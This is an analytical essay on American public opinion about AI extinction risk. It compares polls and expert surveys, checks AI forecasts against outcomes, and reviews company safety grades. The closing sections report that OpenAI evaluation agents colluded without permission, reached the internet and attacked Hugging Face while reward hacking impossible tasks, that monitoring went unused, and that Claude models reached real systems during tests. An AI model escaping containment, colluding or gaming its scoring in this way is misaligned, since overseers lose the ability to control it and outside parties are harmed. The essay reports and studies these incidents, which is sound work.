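So the share expecting more harm could have fallen by 7 points or risen by 3.

A steady total can also hide large changes that cancel out. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. It was 52% in June 2026, exactly as in 2023, but young and middle-aged people had moved in opposite directions:

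| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 52% | 52% |
| Ages 18–29 | 42% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 59% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 61% | 59% |

Much of the recent worsening in opinion of AI came before September. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so most of the rise seems to have come from people who previously had no opinion. The share of people in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys who listed AI as a possible cause of extinction had also risen by August. Anyone comparing late September with a year earlier could easily mistake this existing trend for an effect of Coxon.

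The best before-and-after comparison comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a survey of 1,241 Americans who answered in February or March and again in June or July. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 points, but their general view of AI barely changed. The share who thought AI would have a negative effect on the country fell by 1.4 points, which could easily be chance.

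The same people's answers about AI's effect on the country correlated at 0.64 between the two waves, where 1 would mean that nobody had changed position relative to anyone else. The correlation would have been lower if people were making up an answer each time. Opinions about extinction may be less stable, since most people have had less reason to think about it.

These interviews ended before the alarm, so they don't measure its effect. To isolate that effect, a pollster would have to ask the same people about extinction shortly before and after the alarm. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether Coxon's post, Hubinger's estimate or the president's reply had changed people's answers, because the three came so close together.

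### An hour of argument at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections gathered from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what people thought before and after.

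In two surveys, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change sound larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. The average, using the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The people who moved most were those who had previously heard little about the subject:

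| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

A sceptic might say that newcomers changed their estimates because they knew too little to resist a persuasive speaker, and Soares could reply that they had the most to learn. The survey can't settle this, but it is evidence against the idea that familiarity makes people calm, because before the event people who knew a lot about the subject gave roughly the same estimates as people who knew little. The fall among experts comes from just two people, so it may mean nothing.

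This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Their initial estimates were about twice the average that Rethink Priorities found among US adults in 2023, though the questions differed. Some may have felt they should report more worry after the talk, even anonymously. They also answered right afterwards, so the change may not have lasted. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

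Still, the talk probably has some effect. In Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, reading about extinction also made people rate AI as more capable of causing it. This evidence is firmer because participants were randomly assigned what to read.

### Executives' warnings and a real break-in

An argument that persuades people who buy tickets to hear it may not persuade others. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious looked for a message that would win support for regulating AI. It tested messages on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, using dial tests, in which listeners turn a dial to show their reactions.

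In the first round of dial tests, on 28 and 29 July, participants heard a script that gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious calls the effect sizable and says dangers that people had dismissed as conjecture now seemed real to them.

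Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear one script or the other, so this was not an experiment. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. The groups were small, and the published findings include no scores. The findings suggest but do not establish that citing one concrete incident persuades doubters better than citing several famous names.

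The result also doesn't show that expert warnings fail in general, because Musk, Altman and Amodei sell AI and a listener could reasonably discount what they say about it. An independent scientist, or an employee who had resigned, might have been more persuasive to conservatives.

People in the August groups also mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. But they may have thought of films because the new script acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood. People who recall a film when they hear about a break-in may also be using it to describe a fear they got from the news. To find out whether films cause the fear, researchers would need to show one to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare the two halves some weeks later.

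Worry also made less difference to people's policy views than Engagious had expected. In the first round, people supported all six regulations it proposed whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but were more receptive to specific rules.

### Knowledge and use

If ignorance caused the fear, people who know more about AI should be less afraid. A survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, found the opposite. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports how 2,000 US adults did on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Those who got at least 12 right counted as having high knowledge, and those who got no more than 7 right as having low knowledge. The survey then asked whether various outcomes were good reasons for or against building superintelligence:

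| Called it a good reason | High knowledge | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against: potential human extinction | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Against: AI becoming impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| For: solving all major scientific challenges | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| For: creating abundance | 71% | 67% | 54% |

High scorers were more impressed by both these benefits and the risks. Some of the 31-point gap on extinction may therefore reflect engagement, since someone who has thought little about AI is less likely to call anything a good reason. But the gaps on the benefits are much smaller, so engagement probably doesn't explain the whole extinction gap.

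The scoring is a bigger problem, because the knowledge score partly measures the fear it is supposed to explain. Respondents got one point for knowing that AI can already deceive people and another for knowing that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who is frightened of AI would probably guess "yes" to both without knowing any of the research.

People who used AI daily or claimed advanced or expert knowledge had views closer to those of the low scorers. Support for unrestricted development was 39% among both daily users and low scorers, and 46% among the self-described experts and advanced users. People who claimed this knowledge may have understood something the test missed, or they may have overrated their knowledge.

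Many people seem to overrate their understanding of AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 online survey of 5,154 adults. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample 48%, while random guessing would average 50%.

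Using AI did not seem to make people much less worried either. In the same survey, which did not use a random sample, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

People who use AI more are less likely to expect it to harm the country. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. This correlation could arise because using AI makes people like it, or because people who dislike it avoid it. Heavy users were still almost as likely as non-users to oppose a local data centre (60% and 64%), and most of them thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

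On other measures of knowledge, people who know more are either more worried, as with the test scores, or about equally worried. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. People with and without a degree were about equally likely to be very concerned (39% and 38%). In a YouGov poll early in 2026, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned about technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of all respondents.

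These results show that the public's knowledge of AI is a bad predictor of its fear. Explaining AI to people might be worthwhile, but it may not reassure them. The results don't show that the worried people are right, or even well informed, since half marks on a true-or-false test is a poor score.

### Party

Republicans used to be the more worried party. Tech Brew (2025) recalls that they were about 15 points more concerned than Democrats in Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023. By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to the Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Since then Democrats have become clearly more worried:

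| Poll (2026) | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans was already about as wide in March as YouGov found it to be in September, so neither Coxon nor President Trump's "hoax" posts created it. The gap is also partly in how strongly people are concerned. Quinnipiac's March poll found that 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least "somewhat" concerned.

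A natural explanation is that voters take cues from their party's leaders. Trump returned to office in 2025 and promoted AI, and opinion in the two parties then moved in opposite directions. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Confidence among all adults stayed at about 46%. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar split over AI companies, which the two parties had viewed about equally in 2024. Members of both parties lived through the same two years of AI news, so the news alone can't explain the split.

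But a Democrat could have become more worried without following anyone's lead. If she thinks AI is safe only under good regulation, and she doesn't trust the Trump administration to regulate it, her worry should have risen when Trump took office. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* supports this explanation, finding in February 2026 that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. The two explanations would be easier to tell apart under a Democratic president who warned about AI but promised to regulate it well. Democrats who take their cues from party leaders would stay worried, while those who were worried only because they didn't trust Trump to regulate AI would become less so.

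Cues have had much less effect on what people want done about AI. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Labow found that similar shares of both parties thought it important for the government to keep AI under human control. Her poll began ten days after the president called the danger a hoax, and most Republicans in it still said AI was moving too fast. Voters also don't yet see AI as one party's issue. ScienceBlog reports a survey in which 24% of Americans thought Kamala Harris and Trump would have done about the same job on AI regulation, compared with 7% for immigration.

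Even when the gap between parties is large, a person's party is a poor predictor of their concern about AI. If the parties were equal in size, Quinnipiac's 21-point difference would account for only about 5% of the variation in who is very concerned. Clearer Thinking, which runs psychological studies, found that personal characteristics together explained 8% of the variation in concern about AI, and that politics had no significant effect.

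### Age and sex

Opinions of AI have worsened fastest among young Americans. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 now think it does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. Among all adults, the share rose from 31% to 39% in the last year, returning to about its 2023 level.

Polls differ on whether young people are now as worried about AI as older people. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found a 32-point gap between the youngest and oldest likely voters in the share who were more concerned than excited. Pew's survey of all adults that month found a 4-point gap. The age groups don't match exactly, and likely voters may differ from other adults, but Pew's result is more reliable because Pew recruits its panel at random.

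Jobs are the most obvious reason for young people's growing dislike of AI. McClain and Park found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier, and Gallup found a rise of 13 points in one year. Worry about jobs and dislike of AI rose together, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other. If jobs are the reason, the dislike is weak evidence about whether young people fear extinction. The dislike may not extend to other countries. In Britain, the ONS, the national statistics office, found that 47% of people aged 16 to 29 expected AI to benefit them, compared with 36% of all adults.

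Women are more worried than men. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned. Clearer Thinking also found that being a woman predicted more concern, but only modestly. Lack of contact with AI probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports that American men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots, although men use them more often.

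### Ignorance, events or party?

Ignorance has the least support of the three explanations. The best evidence for it is that newcomers at the Harvard talk were the easiest to alarm, but they had arrived no more worried than anyone else.

There is better evidence that events make people more worried, and the clearest case predates September 2026. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year chatbots became widely known. The increase was 13 to 16 points in every age group. Party can't explain it. Republicans were about 15 points more concerned than Democrats in both 2021 and 2023, so concern must have grown by similar amounts in both parties.

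Party affiliation better explains what has happened since. The share of Americans who are worried has hardly changed in Pew's surveys in three years, but Democrats have become more worried than Republicans. A powerful and unfamiliar technology seems to have made Americans uneasy, and politics then seems to have changed who was most uneasy. Fear of extinction may be changing in the same way. By September 2026 it was well above its 2023 level among liberals but not among conservatives, although both groups had heard about the same rogue agents and the same resignation.

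## How public judgement compares with expert judgement and with events

Whether experts are calmer than the public about AI, as people who dismiss the public's fear often assume, depends on what a pollster asks. The question might be how likely a catastrophe is, how fast AI will advance, or whether AI will be good or bad overall. A researcher might expect AI to advance very fast and benefit most people, and still think there is a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

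### How likely is a catastrophe?

The best-known expert estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. Rethink Priorities had put a similar question to US adults a few months earlier:

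| Group (2023) | Outcome | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Extinction by 2100 | 15% | 26% |
| AI researchers | Extinction or a similar loss of power within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

The typical American gave an estimate three times as high as the typical researcher's. The researchers were asked about more outcomes over a longer period, so the gap might have been wider if the questions had matched.

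But researchers disagree widely among themselves. In the journal version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Hubinger's estimate is therefore not an outlier, although he expects the danger much sooner than most. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", according to the Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. LeCun has no such concerns, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

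Experts are so divided that a voter who says 1% or 20% can't be called wrong, since plenty of researchers would agree with her. The median expert answer can't be treated as the right one, because it depends on which experts are asked. People who publish at AI conferences know how models work, but most don't study how societies collapse or recover, and people who specialise in AI risk may have chosen that work because they were already worried. Expert disagreement doesn't make every answer reasonable, though. In Politico's poll, 17% of Americans said AI was "almost certain" to be capable of destroying humanity. If they meant that it would do so, their view was far from the typical researcher's.

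Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the danger. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to how the survey framed its questions. Some asked researchers to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. The answers are also three years old. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but that was also well before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

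Experts' answers also depend on prompting. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential risk was not the main worry for most of them. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which she can already see.

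A German study compared the two groups on identical questions. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. They recruited 1,100 members of the German public through a survey company and 119 academics with at least basic knowledge of AI, most of them also in Germany. Each participant rated 15 statements chosen at random. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 (will not happen, or negative) to +100 (will happen, or positive):

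| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | +18 | −4 | −22 |
| Average of all 71 statements | +25 | +13 | −4 | −20 |

Both groups thought it unlikely that AI would destroy humanity by the mid-2030s, but the experts were much surer. The public on balance expected humans to lose control of AI, while the experts did not. These ratings are not probabilities, so a rating of −20 doesn't mean a 40% chance. The expert figures for single statements are also imprecise, because each of the 119 experts rated only 15 of the 71 statements, which left about 25 ratings per statement.

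In Brauner and colleagues' figures, the German public rated AI destroying humanity less negatively than the experts did (−43 against −81), although the researchers write the opposite. Ordinary Germans surely mind extinction at least as much as experts do, but many probably stayed near the middle of the scale or answered carelessly, which would also have pulled their likelihood rating towards zero.

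A rough correction suggests that random answers explain only part of the gap. If the public really disliked extinction as much as the experts did, and random answers averaged zero, 46% of the public's answers would have to be random to produce its rating of −43 rather than the experts' −81. Removing the same share from the public's likelihood rating would lower it from −20 to about −37, still far above the experts' −76.

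### Good or bad overall?

The difference is clearer when pollsters ask about AI in general. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, conducted in the second half of 2024. It found the experts among authors and speakers at AI conferences. While 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, only 17% of the public did. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public.

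People who devote their careers to a technology tend to like it, so the gap between expert and public opinion of AI doesn't show that the public is mistaken. Experts may like AI because they understand it, or they may have studied it because they already liked it. They also stand to gain more from it than a call-centre worker does.

Brauner and colleagues looked for a further explanation in how people weigh risks against benefits. They fitted an equation to each group's ratings, which on a scale from −1 to +1 came out as:

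experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

The public judged AI more negatively than the experts did because it saw more risk and much less benefit. Perceived risk also counted nearly twice as much for the public, but the experts started from a lower baseline, and for an average member of the public these two differences cancel out. Putting the public's average ratings, 0.347 for risk and −0.052 for benefit, into the experts' equation gives a value of −0.20, the same as the public's actual verdict.

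Researchers who are optimistic about AI in general may still see a risk of extinction. About 68% of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. A company that cites experts' enthusiasm as a reason not to worry therefore overlooks the risk that many of those same experts see.

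The two groups are closer on policy. More than half of both the experts and the public in Pew's study worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. In a survey of AI researchers that Tech Brew covered in 2025, four in ten said people shouldn't develop AI as quickly as possible, and 29% said they should. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Quinnipiac's figure for the public was 77%. The surveys differ too much to show that researchers have changed their minds, but a politician who wants to slow AI down has the support of many experts as well as much of the public.

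Some of the people who might care most about beating China are also uneasy. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes a 2026 survey of national security leaders. Of those surveyed, 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had already reached or passed the highest level they would accept in pushing to maintain American leadership. Respondents may have set very different limits, so the 61% figure isn't an estimate of the danger. The survey closed before companies disclosed the summer's break-ins.

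### How fast AI would advance

Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction, but the dates of many forecasts about AI progress have passed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. He concluded that the public and superforecasters (people with proven records of predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

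| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
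| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected more of AI on both tests than most forecasters did, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast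 "pure fantasy".

Todd's method makes slow forecasts look somewhat worse than fast ones. If someone predicted in 2025 that AI would reach a milestone by December 2026, and it got there in April, a reviewer writing in October can already see that the forecast was too cautious. A forecast that was too fast can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, for instance, might still prove too high. Many of the misses also share a cause. Progress sped up after 2024, and forecasters who expected it to return to the older trend were wrong on one test after another.

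The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs an expert panel that provides a partial check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. This is a much more optimistic forecast of AI progress than the 2054 answer, but it covers a weaker achievement, and one early result can't show that 60% was too low. The panel also confirms part of Todd's ranking, because most experts expected much slower progress than the company leaders who warn of imminent superintelligence. About half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

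Todd found company leaders slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, a listener who allowed six to 18 months would have done pretty well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. By August 2026 this tracker had graded five prominent predictions and marked four wrong, including claims with specific dates by Amodei, Musk and Altman. Five forecasts picked for their prominence are a poor sample, and the tracker counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, just like one that never comes true. The missed date matters to someone planning a product launch, but a government preparing for dangerous AI would probably have lost more by ignoring the forecast than by believing it a year too soon.

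This is consistent with the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders covered, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. They were judging the pace rather than predicting it, and a person can think AI is moving too fast and still underestimate how fast it will move next year.

In Todd's comparison, voters also expected less AI progress than occurred. This weakens the explanation that they fear AI because they believed the industry's hype, since people who believed it should have expected too much progress.

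### Do the answers fit together?

People who fear AI can also be wrong by contradicting themselves. In the Yahoo and YouGov poll that Android Central covered, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that it would become "so intellectually advanced" that humans couldn't control it. At least 24% (61 + 63 − 100) therefore thought both were likely, and as many as 61% could have.

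The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. A system no cleverer than a person could still be hard to control if it worked much faster or ran as thousands of copies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got out of OpenAI's control without being superhuman. In the same poll, 64% thought AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can, so some respondents may have imagined machines that equal people but never surpass them.

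But many people would take "so intellectually advanced" to mean cleverer than humans. On that reading, at most one of the two statements can come true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Someone could still put each at 45% and call both "somewhat likely", but they would contradict themselves if they thought each was more likely than not. YouGov didn't ask for probabilities, so we can't tell from the poll how many of the 24% contradicted themselves.

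Experts also give inconsistent answers. AI Impacts asked one group of researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similar loss of power, and another group how likely this was to happen because humans could not control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. The researchers also gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance to machines being able to do every occupation until 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. Inconsistency is therefore not a reason to dismiss the public's view while accepting the experts'.

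### From capability to harm

Forecasters who correctly predict AI's capabilities may still be wrong about its effects on people. Todd calls *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, one of the most accurate forecasts, because AI has advanced 70–90% as fast as the scenario described. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. Company leaders have also forecast the pace fairly well. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the danger very small, but Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, thinks that would take many years. Their success at predicting test scores can't show which of them is right.

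Pace does affect the danger, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts saw about five times as much risk of a deadly AI catastrophe, one that kills at least 10% of the world's population, if AI advances rapidly than if it advances slowly. Faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. An expert who was wrong about the pace should therefore reconsider her estimate of the risk. Suppose she had put the risk at 1% in a slow world and 5% in a rapid one, and had given the rapid world a 20% chance:

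0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

If the past 18 months persuade her that rapid AI progress has a 70% chance, her estimate rises to 3.8%, although she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous AI is at either speed. These numbers are invented, and other considerations could lower her estimate. For example, some of the Institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

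Great capability does not quickly produce every effect that people expect. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output. Someone who knew in early 2025 how well AI would do at mathematics in 2026 might easily have wrongly predicted mass unemployment as well.

The public's record is nearly the reverse. The public underestimated AI progress, but most people in the Yahoo poll expected AI to get beyond human control, and within a year some models had escaped from their developers' test environments. The escapes don't prove them right, because they were predicting something more drastic and permanent, and the companies regained control. But they had worried about the right kind of failure. Frontier companies knew much better than the public what their models would soon be able to do, and still ran them in test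 environments that failed to contain them.

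## Whether the companies have prepared for the dangers they describe

A company can lack foresight by failing to see a danger coming, by seeing it and failing to prepare, or by preparing and then dropping the preparations when they become expensive. Each of these charges needs its own evidence. A long record of warnings, for example, shows only that a company saw the danger.

### Did they see it coming?

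OpenAI was already cautious about releasing GPT-2 in 2019. Its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, later accused the company of "rewriting history" about that release, according to Fortune (2025). He thought a new OpenAI post on safety favoured releasing models unless there was indisputable evidence of immediate danger.

The companies made more specific predictions in their safety frameworks, which set out what abilities would make a model dangerous and how the company would respond. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, when language models did little more than chat. The policy consisted of if-then commitments (Anthropic, 2026). If a model knew enough biology to help someone make a weapon, for instance, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety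 Levels, or ASLs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

These documents identified some of the right dangers. OpenAI's framework had a "Critical" level for hacking ability, and in August 2026 the company found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached it. Developers had also known for years about reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from about a decade ago that played a boat-racing game by repeatedly collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

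The companies also had outside warnings. In February and March 2026, the independent evaluator METR tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet have made one that was hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

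Anthropic was worse at predicting whether it would be able to recognise the danger. It admits that its thresholds proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

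Anthropic also misjudged how governments and rivals would react. It had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade them to act, but ambiguous evidence persuaded few of them.

### How outsiders grade the preparation

The most detailed independent ratings come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using American school grades from A+ down to F. These are the results for the five American companies, as given by the Future of Life Institute:

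| Area (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
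| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

Existential safety was the weakest area, or tied for weakest, for each of the nine companies. The reviewers credited efforts such as Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring and Meta's provisions on loss of control, but judged them "entirely inadequate". They also questioned the industry's reliance on studying a model's inner workings and reading its written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention".

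The Institute, which organised the open letters for a pause and against superintelligence, is not a neutral rater. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the reviewers also have serious concerns about advanced AI. David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the most worried reviewers gave the lowest grades. If the whole panel graded too harshly, every company's grade would be too low, but the companies' ranking might still be right.

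The grades also partly measure how much a company tells the public. Reviewers relied largely on published documents and a company survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and they took the bottom four places. They may be the least careful, or they may have done safety work that the reviewers did not see. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers who release their models for anyone to adapt, and said these developers' business customers can build in their own safeguards. It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk.

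The poor marks for existential safety are easier to trust because people at Anthropic and OpenAI admit that nobody has a finished plan for controlling superintelligence.

The reviewers also advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before using it widely within the company. Within days of the index's release, agents running mainly on a model that OpenAI had never meant to release attacked Hugging Face. Following the advice might not have prevented this, because the attack happened during an evaluation.

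### What the break-ins revealed

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in that evaluation apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated without permission and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, so this was reward hacking on a scale nobody had publicly documented.

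By its own account, OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack. In late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the May discovery was. They dealt with the immediate fault, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI also had software that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations.

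The evaluation gave the agents a reason to cheat. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR found that some were impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack. OpenAI knew that its models cheated, and should have expected them to try hardest to cheat on tasks they could not do honestly.

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it was using in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had revised and expanded its monitoring by then, so the version available in July might have done less well.

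Anthropic, by contrast, did not know that its models had broken into anything. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, which it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January. In each case, Claude had been told that its exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected to real systems.

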